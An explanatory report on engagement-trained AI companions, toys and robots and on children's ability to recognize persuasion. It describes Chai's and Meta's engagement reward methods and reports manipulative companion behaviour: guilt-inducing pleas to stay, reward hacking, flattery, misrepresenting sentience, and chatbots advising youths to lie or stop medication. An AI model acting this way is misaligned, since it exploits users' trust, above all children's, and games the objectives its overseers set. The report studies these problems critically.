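# Companion agents trained for engagement and users who cannot recognize persuasion

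## What are engagement-trained companions, and what does it mean to recognize persuasion?

A companion agent is a chatbot, toy, voice assistant or robot designed to maintain an ongoing, friendly relationship with its user. Companies sell companions to lonely adults, teenagers and the parents of three-year-olds. Most recent companions run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Companies can measure engagement, meaning how long conversations last, how much time people spend with the product and how often they return. Developers can then use those measurements to train the system, or to choose between versions of it, so that it gets better at keeping people talking. Such training raises a particular problem when the user is a child, or an adult who does not realize that someone has shaped the conversation to influence them.

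Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels with a screen for a face, shows the problem on a small scale. Its maker markets it for ages five to ten. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) describe what happened when testers tried to stop playing with it. One tester asked how the robot would feel if they left. "I would feel very sad if you went away," it replied, adding that the tester meant a lot to it. The testers were adults, and this one had asked a leading question, but a child might well ask it too.

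An adult might notice several things here that a six-year-old would not. Software produced the words, and the company that built the robot probably does better if children play with it for longer. Telling someone who is leaving that you will be sad is also a well-known way to get them to stay, and most adults have heard it from a relative. An adult might even doubt the robot's affection, since the same robot could not name a tester's favourite colour immediately after he had told it. A six-year-old may notice only that a friend is sad, and think it would be kind to stay.

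Many children think a talking machine can be a friend. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a 2026 commentary by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker in a pediatrics journal, cites a 2021 study of 6- to 10-year-olds and a familiar voice assistant. In the study, 65% of the children believed that such an assistant can be a friend, 46% that it can think, and 41% that they could trust it with a secret. They formed these beliefs about assistants far less fluent than today's.

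### The forms companions take

Chat apps such as Character.AI and Replika let users talk by text or voice with a character, often one they have customized. Samia Firmino spent a year researching more than 100 companion apps. In a UNICEF interview, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), she says the companions can usually message the user first, send "selfies", recall personal details and describe emotions of their own. Users can also buy them virtual flowers.

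Talking toys put a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection inside a plush animal or a plastic figure. The language model usually comes from another company. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, for instance, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default when Murray and colleagues tested it. Social robots like Miko 3 add a face and a body that moves. Voice assistants are a borderline case, since people mostly use them for timers and weather, though the 2021 study suggests that children may see more in them than that. General chatbots are also borderline. ChatGPT wasn't designed as a companion, but some people use it as one, which makes companion users harder to count.

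A reward is the number a learning system is trained to increase. Training on helpfulness ratings pushes the system towards answers that people rate as helpful, while training on minutes of conversation pushes it towards longer conversations. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a character, celebrity or machine that the person experiences as friendship. The idea comes from research on radio and television audiences, who could feel close to a presenter who had never heard of them. A companion's replies make it harder to see that the bond is one-sided. Murray and colleagues contrast AI toys with dolls and imaginary friends, whose side of the friendship comes entirely from the child's imagination. An AI toy produces that side itself, and even tells the child that it likes them back.

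### How many young people use them

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), published for the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in April and May 2025. In the most commonly quoted result, 72% of the teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. About half (52%) used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

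The 72% figure deserves some caution because the survey's definition included ChatGPT and Claude when people used them "as companions" but excluded homework helpers, so teenagers had to decide for themselves which uses counted. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large. Other answers in the survey are more informative about relationships. A third of all the teenagers used companions for some social purpose, such as practising conversation, emotional support or role-play, and 9% described the companion as a friend or best friend. Among users, 80% spent more time with their real friends than with companions, and 6% spent less. These answers suggest that experimentation is very widespread but that a much smaller group of users is attached to their companions.

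Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) provides newer data that includes younger children but covers AI in general. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two thirds had used an AI chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Of the children who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, as had 29% of users aged 9 to 12. A quarter of the children who had confided in AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. But when asked whom they would turn to first about their feelings, only 5% of all the children chose a chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult.

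For children under nine, the available figures are more about parents and shops than about the children themselves. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reported that 49% of parents had bought an AI toy or were considering it. In November 2026, a coalition of child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Many of the listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18.

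Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports a national poll in which 70% of parents said it was very or extremely important that an AI toy help their child learn. Only 22% wanted the toy to serve as a companion, and 56% specifically did not.

### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

The usual account of recognizing persuasion comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. People have their own ideas about what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and they use those ideas when someone tries to persuade them. Wright had earlier called this the "schemer schema", as Nielsen, Bellger and Siems note in a paper applying the model to corporate image campaigns.

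In the model, a person facing a persuasion attempt draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the matter under discussion, such as what a car buyer knows about cars. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, such as who the car dealer is, what the dealer stands to gain and whether the dealer tends to be honest. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion itself. According to the textbook notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, it consists of beliefs about the tactics marketers use, the psychological steps by which those tactics work, how effective and fair they are, and the goals of both sides, including one's own goals in coping with the attempt.

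Friestad and Wright's most useful idea here is the change of meaning. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits him, and he then learns that she earns a commission. He first took her words as information about the jacket, but now he takes them as information about her. He may think less of her, discount the compliment, or decide that he likes the jacket anyway and buy it. In Friestad and Wright's model, coping with persuasion does not have to mean resisting it. Persuasion knowledge gives the customer some control over the outcome, because he can now decide how much weight to give the compliment.

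Miko's reply works the same way. A child who takes it at face value sees the robot's sadness as a reason to stay. That reason is much weaker for someone who recognizes the reply as a tactic and treats the sadness as a fact about how the robot talks.

A child can lack all three kinds of knowledge. On the topic, the child may not know whether a robot can be sad. The persuader, or "agent" in the model, is whoever the target holds responsible for the attempt. An adult can hold the company responsible, but a young child may see only the robot, which has no obvious motive apart from liking the child. Knowledge of persuasion itself develops gradually through childhood, and beginning to learn that commercials are meant to sell things does not teach a child to be wary of a friend's feelings.

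People may also fail to use what they know about persuasion. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), as summarized in the same textbook notes, found that people infer an ulterior motive more readily when the motive comes easily to mind and they have attention to spare. A customer talking with a salesperson has less attention to spare than a bystander does. A child absorbed in a game with a talking toy is in the same position as the customer, or a worse one.

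Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, say that the model's original article has grown in importance over three decades. But they define persuasion knowledge as literacy about common *marketing* tactics and what marketers hope to accomplish with them. This definition fits companions less well, because much of what a companion says promotes no product.

### Time, purchases and beliefs

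Persuasive intent is the aim of changing what someone believes, wants or does. A company can use a companion to pursue at least three distinct aims of this kind.

A companion may encourage the user to spend more time with it. Miko 3 awards "gems" for each day of play, which children exchange for digital stickers. The reply about feeling sad also encourages more use, whether or not anyone planned it.

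A companion may steer a user toward a purchase. After each exchange, the Miko 3 robot displayed four suggestions for what to do next. Murray and colleagues found that the last one sometimes opened Disney or Barbie content available only to subscribers, at $14.99 a month. The robot also showed these suggestions to families who had not subscribed, so a child could tap one, find the content locked and go to find a parent.

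Or the company may want to change beliefs or behaviour beyond the product, such as what a user thinks about a political question or whether a child brushes her teeth. Such influence can be benign, and it can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. Radesky and colleagues argue that children who have grown attached to a machine are more likely to follow its advice, and they cite reports of chatbots telling young people how to lie to their parents or to stop taking medication.

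These aims reinforce one another. Spending time with a companion builds a child's attachment to it, and the company can then charge for access. Radesky and colleagues describe a paywall between user and chatbot as one way of doing this, and Common Sense Media found toys whose makers advertised them as always available but limited free use to 30 hours a month. A business may value the time users spend mainly because it leads to purchases.

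However, the law has mostly covered purchases. Under rules on children's advertising, what matters is whether a message promotes a product and whether a child can tell it apart from the entertainment around it. Engagement training is meant to increase the time users spend with the companion. "I would feel very sad if you went away" names no product and has no sponsor, so an official would not find an advertisement in it. The child also lacks some of the clues that help people realize someone is selling to them, because a request for ten more minutes of play has no price tag or brand name.

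### Trained for engagement, or written to charm

Miko's reply does not prove that somebody trained the robot to keep children talking, because a tester would hear the same sentence whether or not anyone had. The company may have rewarded replies that kept users talking, and this one did well. But a developer may instead have written an instruction telling the model to act as a loving best friend. Or the model may have said it without any such instruction, since language models learn from human writing, and people in stories are often sad at partings.

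The toy tests can't settle the matter, and some of the behavior they found looks more like clumsiness than optimization. When a tester told Miko 3 "I want to play with my friends," the robot started playing a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues thought this could easily draw a child back in, but they did not know whether the company intended it. The robot also sometimes misheard its own name as that of a shooting game, so the video seems at least as likely to have been an error as a deliberate design. Spichak (2026) describes a different toy that answered a five-year-old's "I love you" with a reminder to follow the guidelines, a reply that engagement training would probably have eliminated.

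Large chat platforms are only a little easier to judge. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Chatbots Accommodate* that companies rarely disclose what they reward their models for. They therefore used about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate which reward would best explain how each system responded to vulnerable users. Replika, for example, consistently asked follow-up questions. A system rewarded for long conversations would be expected to do this, but so would one that a writer had told to be a caring listener. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover the objective a company trained on.

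The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a developer wrote the charm, someone can read, argue about and change the script. If training produced it, there may be no written instruction to "make the child feel guilty". Deleting the offending sentence leaves in place the reward that favoured it, so the system can arrive at another that works as well. Trained behaviour can also vary with the user, so a tester may never see what a particular child sees. The public evidence shows that the toys in these tests are engaging, sometimes in troubling ways, but not that their makers trained them on engagement.

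## How does an agent learn to hold a user's attention?

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. In 2023, when the app had millions of daily users, its researchers published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which explains in unusual detail how they got people to talk to those characters for longer. The language models it describes are long out of date, but the method is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and the newer systems that companies have described use many of the same parts.

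### Chai's method, step by step

The team started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made the chatbot's replies "bland and uninteresting".

Next, Irvine and colleagues needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to judge tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so they used the past behavior of the app's users. For their simplest rule, they assumed that people leave a conversation because the last few replies didn't interest them, so they labeled the last K replies 0 and every earlier reply 1.

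Take a conversation of ten turns, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply, and set K = 2. Replies 1 to 8 get a 1, and replies 9 and 10 get a 0. Put another way, a reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. Two messages followed reply 8, one followed reply 9, and none followed reply 10. (The formula printed in the paper puts reply 9 in both groups, but the text makes clear that K = 2 means the final two replies count as unengaging.)

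Nobody has to read the conversation to do this. Reply 10 gets a 0 even if the user left after it because dinner was ready. Such accidents matter less over millions of conversations, since they happen after good and bad replies alike.

The team then trained a second, smaller language model to predict these labels. This is the reward model. For the chatbot's reply $r_i$, it estimates

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

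where $y_i$ is the label, $u_{1:i}$ are the user's messages so far and $r_{1:i-1}$ are the chatbot's earlier replies. In words, R is the estimated probability that this reply, at this point in this conversation, is an engaging one. "Engaging" means only that the user would go on talking.

The last step happens while somebody is using the app. The chatbot drafts N replies to each message, the reward model scores them all, and the app sends the one with the highest score. Chai mostly used N = 4. As an invented example, suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. The four drafts might be a plain good night (scoring 0.55), a good night with a joke (0.62), a question about her plans for tomorrow (0.71) and a confession that the character has been keeping a secret from her (0.83). The app would send the confession, and the user would have no way of knowing about the other three drafts.

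### What the tests found

Chai's main measure was mean conversation length. If $m$ conversations last $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_m$ turns, it is

$$\text{mean conversation length} = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_m}{m}$$

The researchers ran A/B tests, randomly assigning some users to a chatbot with the reward model and others to the same chatbot without it. The reward model increased the mean number of turns per conversation by up to 70%. It also increased retention, measured as the share of new users still using the app 30 days after their first conversation, by more than 30%. The retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 new users.

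The 70% figure is a best case, and the largest gain in the paper's tables is 51%. The paper was also released unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results. Still, with random assignment and groups this large, it's hard to doubt that the method worked.

Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million labelled replies, and each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. An app collects this kind of data by having users, so a popular companion can improve its reward model more easily than a new one can.

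The paper compares three reward models trained on different labels. The first predicted whether users would leave a reply alone rather than press a button to make the chatbot try again. The second predicted whether the conversation would continue, and the third predicted both.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in mean conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
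| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies for continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. So "engagement" covers at least two things, since replies that prolong a conversation don't necessarily bring the user back the next month. This is mildly reassuring, because a company that wants users to return has a commercial reason to avoid replies they dislike. But the button records dissatisfaction only when users notice it and act on it, and a child who mistakes a manipulative reply for kindness has no reason to press it.

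The average also leaves out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% (about 500 conversations) had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations make an average unstable, so the researchers had a sound statistical reason to count only those of up to 100 messages. But the longest conversations are the ones a worried parent would want to look at first. Chai also limited people on the free version to 70 messages a day, so longer conversations led more users to reach the paywall.

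### What another message can mean

A user may write again because she is enjoying the story, because the character said something alarming, or because she feels guilty about leaving the character alone. The training data labels all three cases the same way, as a continued conversation. If users tend to reply after the character says "I would feel very sad if you went away", a reward model trained to predict whether they write again will score that line highly.

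Asking users would separate some of these cases, and Chai asked for star ratings on about 5% of replies. But 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, so a model could learn little from them. The best reward model trained on ratings lengthened conversations by about 10%, much less than the models trained on whether people kept talking did.

There is some evidence that certain kinds of messages precede longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chats of a group that included a few people who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message without it. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations.

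Romantic replies are correlated with longer conversations, but they may not cause them. A user who is already falling for a chatbot will talk to it more and will also draw more romantic replies out of it. A reward model trained on logs like these learns the correlation, so it will tend to give romantic replies high scores whether or not they lengthened the conversations.

### Selecting replies and changing the model

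Chai's 2023 tests did not change the chatbot, so switching off the reward model would have returned users to the original. Selection is also limited to replies the chatbot already writes.

Suppose 5% of the replies a chatbot drafts would make the user feel guilty, and the reward model always scores those highest. With four drafts, the chance that at least one is guilt-inducing is $1 - 0.95^4$, so selecting the highest-scoring draft raises the share of such messages from 5% to about 19%. With 16 drafts, it would be 56%. Chai found that going from 4 drafts to 16 lengthened conversations by about 14%, but every extra draft takes computing time, and conversations became 6% shorter when the researchers added two seconds of artificial delay.

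Now suppose the developer retrains the chatbot to imitate the winning replies, so that 19% of its drafts are guilt-inducing. The developer then repeats the process, with four drafts each time. The share rises to 56% after the second round and 96% after the third. Real training is messier, but the example shows why retraining the model can make guilt-inducing replies much more common than selection alone can.

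Reinforcement learning changes the model in a similar way. The chatbot writes several replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring replies more likely. The process then repeats with the adjusted chatbot. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the chatbot may drift into odd text that happens to score well. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Because trained behaviour can vary with the user, a chatbot may learn to use a tactic mainly on gameable users, meaning people who can be led by harmful means to give the feedback the system is trained to obtain.

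### What companies have disclosed since

Chai no longer relies on selection alone. In a 2025 company release that the television station WFMJ published, Chai lists several methods that change a model's parameters, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The company credits its methods with more engaging conversations and better 30-day retention. On its website, the *Applied Research* page links better AI to increases in "monetization and engagement", and the *AI Post Training* page says the company develops its models by "optimizing for user retention". These sources are promotional and much less detailed than the 2023 paper, but they leave little doubt that Chai aims to keep users engaged and returning.

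*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the Meta model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly the average user engages during a test, and depth is the amount of engagement among users who engage at all. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight versions, each for a week on randomly chosen users, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

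Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict what users would do. One, p(continue), estimates the probability that the user will write again within ten minutes, which is very close to Chai's label. The researchers decided against using these predictions directly in reinforcement learning because the predictions were too easy to exploit. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common, so a chatbot trained to earn thumbs-ups could learn to flatter. But p(continue) still influenced training indirectly, by helping to choose the example replies on which Meta fine-tuned the chatbot.

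The reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, yet depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had become better at earning high scores from the reward model than at engaging people. Nie and colleagues responded by aiming to keep that rate below 65% in later versions, and engagement rose again. This safeguard protects the engagement figures, but it wouldn't catch a chatbot that engaged people by making them anxious. Meta did have separate safety filters for training data and replies, but the paper lists language, region and conversation length among the main characteristics for balancing the data, and not age.

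An earlier Meta paper shows how much an agent's behavior depends on the label used to train it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's general assistant to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand gets one. The team combined a reward for predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried different weights. The version with the most weight on hearts earned 28% more of them, but its average helpfulness score fell by about 16%. The gains in hearts were biggest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

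The assistant also said goodbye more often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. In some conversations the assistant said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't left. Training on users' reactions can therefore produce a chatbot that ends conversations too early. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later, but the assistant learned to write replies that earned hearts, and those did not always keep users active.

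Less is known about the best-known companion apps. Blockchain News reported in 2025 that Character.AI's Kaiju models go through reinforcement learning "based on user feedback" as part of their safety process. That could mean complaints about harmful replies or signs of enjoyment, and the two would produce very different companions. In an exploratory comparison within an outside audit of Replika, Chu and colleagues found that it gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. This suggests that Replika's replies vary with the user but doesn't explain why. None of these accounts comes from a toy maker.

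### Robots that learned from children's faces

University researchers have published work on machines that learn from young children's engagement. A group at the MIT Media Lab built Tega, a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear with a smartphone for a face, to help children learn. Parents gave their consent. But the robot's learning method would work just as well if the goal were to keep children playing.

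*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-month study in three preschool classrooms. Thirty-four children aged 3 to 5 played a Spanish vocabulary game on a tablet with the robot Tega as a teammate. Commercial software used images of each child's face from a phone camera to estimate the child's engagement and valence (how positive the expression was).

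The robot's situation at any moment, called its state, combined four things: three levels of valence, two levels of engagement, whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds, and whether the last answer was right. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. The robot could respond in seven ways. Six were emotional displays, such as excitement, frustration or a yawn, and the seventh was to do nothing. After each response it received a reward of

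$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{valence} + 100}{2} + 0.6 \cdot \text{engagement}$$

where valence runs from −100 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 100. A child with a neutral face and an engagement score of 50 earned the robot 50 points. If the child then brightened to a valence of 60 and an engagement of 80, the robot earned 80.

The robot kept a table with a value for every combination of state and response, 168 in all. It updated these values using SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method:

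$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of response $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and response. $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts later rewards. If a response leads to more reward than the table predicted, its value goes up. In the first session the robot chose at random three quarters of the time, to see what worked on this child. By the third session it chose at random a quarter of the time, and otherwise picked the response with the highest value.

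The researchers compared nine children who had the learning robot with nine whose robot kept its original behaviour, after excluding children who had too few sessions or could not follow the English instructions. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 points with the other. The researchers found no comparable effect on engagement, even though engagement had more weight than valence in the reward. Of the gestures and expressions they analysed, only a yawn significantly changed children's engagement, and the yawn lowered it. With only nine children in each group, these results are suggestive at best.

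Two details matter for companions. First, the children's valence dropped sharply when the robot acted sad, so a reward that includes valence discourages sad displays. A reward based only on whether the child stays would not discourage them, and would favour them if they kept children in their seats. Second, the reward did not depend on learning Spanish, even though the robot could detect whether an answer was right. Children did learn some of the words, but a robot that kept them smiling while they learned none would have scored just as well.

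*A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) added the child's learning to the reward. The study involved 67 children aged 4 to 6, all bilingual or learning English, and lasted three months. The robot, Tega, told each child a story from a library of 81 picture books, asked questions along the way, and then invited the child to retell it. Tega distinguished 20 states, based on how the child answered questions and how animated the child's face was. Its six actions were types of sentence, which combined familiar or unfamiliar words with grammar below, at or above the child's level. It chose books according to their mix of these sentences.

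Half of the reward was for engagement and half was for learning. The engagement score depended on the child's facial animation, ranked from n = 1 (lowest) to n = 4 (highest) against that child's own range. The score was 25n if the child answered the robot's question and 25(n − 5) if not. The learning score for the retelling was −100 if the child used no phrase matching the robot's sentence, 0 for a matching phrase with familiar words and easy grammar, 50 if either the words or the grammar were harder, and 100 if both were.

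Suppose a child responds to two sentences from a story. The first sentence thrills the child (n = 4), who answers the question but uses none of the sentence in the retelling, so it scores 100 for engagement and −100 for learning. The child is less animated during the second (n = 2), but answers the question and later repeats an unfamiliar word from it in a fairly complex phrase, so it scores 50 for engagement and 100 for learning.

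| Reward | Thrilling sentence | Instructive sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 100 | 50 |
| Half engagement, half learning | 0 | 75 |

The robot would learn to prefer thrilling sentences if it were rewarded for engagement alone, and instructive ones under the combined reward. But if learning counts for only a share $w$ of the reward, the thrilling sentence gets $100 - 200w$ and the instructive one gets $50 + 50w$, so the robot would still prefer the thrilling sentence whenever $w$ is below 0.2. A company could therefore truthfully say that it rewarded its toy for teaching, even if the toy behaved almost exactly as it would have without that reward. Park and colleagues included the engagement term so that the robot would not always choose the most difficult book.

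The researchers tested the children on 25 unusual words from the stories, with a picture test on which guessing gives a 75% error rate. Error rates fell from 74% to 51% among children whose robot adapted to them, from 75% to 61% among those who heard a fixed series of books, and from 79% to 75% among those who had no robot. The children with the adaptive robot also leaned forward more often during the stories and showed more physical arousal, as measured by wrist sensors.

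A robot can adapt to children as young as four in ways that hold their attention and teach them something. But Park and colleagues' study had no group whose robot was rewarded for engagement alone, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from also rewarding learning. The robot also had little data to learn from. After eight sessions it had tried each combination of state and action fewer than four times on average, and its behaviour was still changing. A chat app that pools conversations from millions of users doesn't have this shortage, but it has no equivalent of the retelling, which let Park and colleagues check whether the children got what they were supposed to out of the sessions. To create one, a company selling companions to children would first have to decide what the companion is supposed to do for the child.

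## When do children learn to recognize and resist persuasion?

The MIT robot Tega learned from the faces of children as young as three. Psychologists have studied since the late 1960s whether children that young can recognize attempts to influence them, but nearly always with television commercials. Commercials are easier to recognize as persuasion than a companion is, because they have a clear beginning and end, show a product and don't respond to the child. If most children are eight when they understand what a commercial is for, they may well be older before they understand why a company would sell a toy that says it misses them.

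### Four abilities

Most later work starts from the conclusions of an American Psychological Association (APA) task force. *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004) found that children can usually tell a commercial from a programme by the age of 4 or 5. Younger children often describe a commercial as a scene from the show around it. The ability to tell them apart is easy to overrate because researchers test it by playing clips and asking children what they are watching. A five-year-old may pass because commercials are shorter or funnier than programmes, without knowing what commercials are for.

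Children find advertisements harder to spot when no break separates them from the entertainment. *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2023), a staff review of the evidence from the US Federal Trade Commission, reports that even preschoolers can recognize an online commercial that has a "skip" button or a voiceover telling them to buy something. But in research by the company SuperAwesome, fewer than half of 5- to 11-year-olds recognized an influencer's advertisement or an unboxing video (in which someone opens a product on camera) as advertising. *Children's Recognition of Advertisements* suggests that young children are also much worse at recognizing advertisements on web pages than on television.

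Understanding that an advertisement is meant to persuade comes later, at about 7 or 8, according to the task force. Researchers usually test this by interviewing children. In 1973, Ward and Wackman asked children aged 5 to 12 what commercials were for, and grouped them by level of thinking instead of by age. The lowest group, who could not set aside their own point of view and take the advertiser's, included 53% of the 5- and 6-year-olds and 41% of the 7- and 8-year-olds. A 1997 meta-analysis of 23 studies found a correlation of 0.37 between age and understanding of advertising's intent, so age accounted for only about 14% of the variation between children.

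A child may know that a commercial is meant to sell cereal and still believe everything in it. Wilcox and colleagues divide a mature understanding of advertising into four parts: knowing that the advertiser has different interests from the viewer, that it intends to persuade, that its message is biased, and that the message should therefore be interpreted differently. Far fewer studies have tested the last two. Their task force concluded only that these depend on understanding persuasion and so develop no earlier than age 7 or 8. In one experiment, 6-year-olds who wanted a place on a team did not describe themselves more favourably to get it. Children who don't yet think to exaggerate their own merits probably won't suspect a cereal company of exaggerating either.

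Finally, the child has to remember all this while watching. According to psychologists who study memory, children of about 7 to 11 can use what they know about advertising if something prompts them, while children of 12 and over can more often recall it unprompted. Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy* that asking a child whether a video was trying to sell something may itself be the prompt, so a questionnaire can't show whether the child had already thought of it.

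Children who watch a lot of television, and so presumably see more commercials, do not seem to understand the purpose of commercials any better than other children of the same age.

### The dispute over age eight

Some psychologists think that children have the necessary concepts well before eight. Moses and Baldwin made this case in 2005, and Moses (2009), in *Research on Child Development*, restates it. They start from theory of mind, the understanding that other people have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. Two-year-olds already know that someone else can want something different from what they want. By 4 or 5, children can reason about false beliefs, and between 5 and 7 they begin to understand beliefs about other people's beliefs. From these findings Moses predicts the earliest age at which a child could understand each of an advertiser's aims:

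- At 3, the child can understand that the advertiser wants people to buy the product.
- Between 3 and 5, the child begins to see that the advertiser is giving information and that some of it may mislead.
- Between 4 and 6, the child may begin to see that the advertiser is trying to change what people want and believe.
- Between 6 and 8, the child may understand that the advertiser is promoting the product and so gives a one-sided picture of it.

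These predictions assume ideal conditions, with a very simple commercial and obvious clues to what the advertiser wants. Moses expects much older children, and adults too, to miss the purpose of real advertising. But he thinks that by age 7 or 8, children probably have the concepts they need and fail because they lack executive function (the ability to control their own attention, thoughts and actions). Executive function continues to develop through adolescence.

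Other researchers have found that this understanding is still uncommon well after age eight. The Advertising Association's *Children and commercial communications* (2011), a literature review commissioned by the British advertising industry, describes work by Oates, Blades and Gunter in which no 6-year-olds talked about advertising in terms of persuasion. Only about 25% of 8-year-olds and 33% of 10-year-olds did. The Swedish researcher Bjurström concluded in 1994 that most children reach a fuller understanding only at around 12 or later, though he accepted that some get there sooner.

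Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Children may understand more than they can put into words, and interviews measure only what they say. In 1980, Donohue and colleagues tried to get around this by showing children aged 3 to 6 a cereal commercial and then two pictures, one of a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket and one of a child watching television. About 80% chose the supermarket as what the commercial was meant to get them to do. That result would put the crucial age at least two years earlier. But half the children would be expected to choose correctly by guessing, and others could have chosen the supermarket picture just because it had cereal in it. Several later attempts to replicate the finding failed.

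Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009), in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, showed three commercials to 296 Dutch children aged 8 to 12. For each one, they asked, "Does this commercial want you to buy" the product, and then whether it wanted them to like it. On average, the children said yes 2.5 times out of 3 to the question about buying and 1.9 times to the question about liking. Random guessing would average 1.5. The right answer was always "yes", so a child who agreed with everything would have scored 3 out of 3.

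The two questions were meant to separate selling intent from persuasive intent. A child understands selling intent if she knows that the advertiser wants her to buy the product, and persuasive intent if she also knows that the advertiser is trying to change what she thinks or feels. Earlier work by the same Dutch team found that understanding of selling intent increases from about age 8, and understanding of persuasive intent only at about 10. Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011) drew the same distinction in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, which tested Australian children with a McDonald's commercial. Even at 11 and 12, only 40% understood its persuasive intent.

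A three-year-old could conceivably know that a commercial is for getting people to buy things, while a ten-year-old may still be unable to explain that it works on her feelings. The ten-year-old's difficulty matters more for companions, because a plea like Miko's is for the child to stay, not to buy anything. The interviews may underestimate what children know, but they are closer to life with a companion in that nobody in either setting asks the child a leading question about what the company wants.

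### Does knowing about persuasion protect children?

There is only weak evidence that children who recognize persuasion can resist it, although that assumption is largely why people care about these ages. In *Does advertising literacy mediate the effects of advertising on children?*, Livingstone and Helsper (2006) compared research on what children understand about advertising with separate research on how it affects them, focusing on food. They found no good evidence that advertising affects teenagers less than small children, as it should if understanding protected them. They suggested that different techniques work at different ages, so a cartoon character might persuade a five-year-old and a clever argument a fifteen-year-old.

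Rozendaal and colleagues tested whether understanding advertising protects children from its influence. They estimated how much advertising each child saw from how often the child watched six television programmes, and asked how often commercials made the child want things such as toys, computer games and ringtones. Children who saw more advertising wanted more, with exposure accounting for about 10% of the variation. This link was just as strong among children who were good at recognizing commercials or knew that commercials are meant to sell. Among children who understood persuasive intent, the link was weaker for 10- to 12-year-olds but stronger for younger children.

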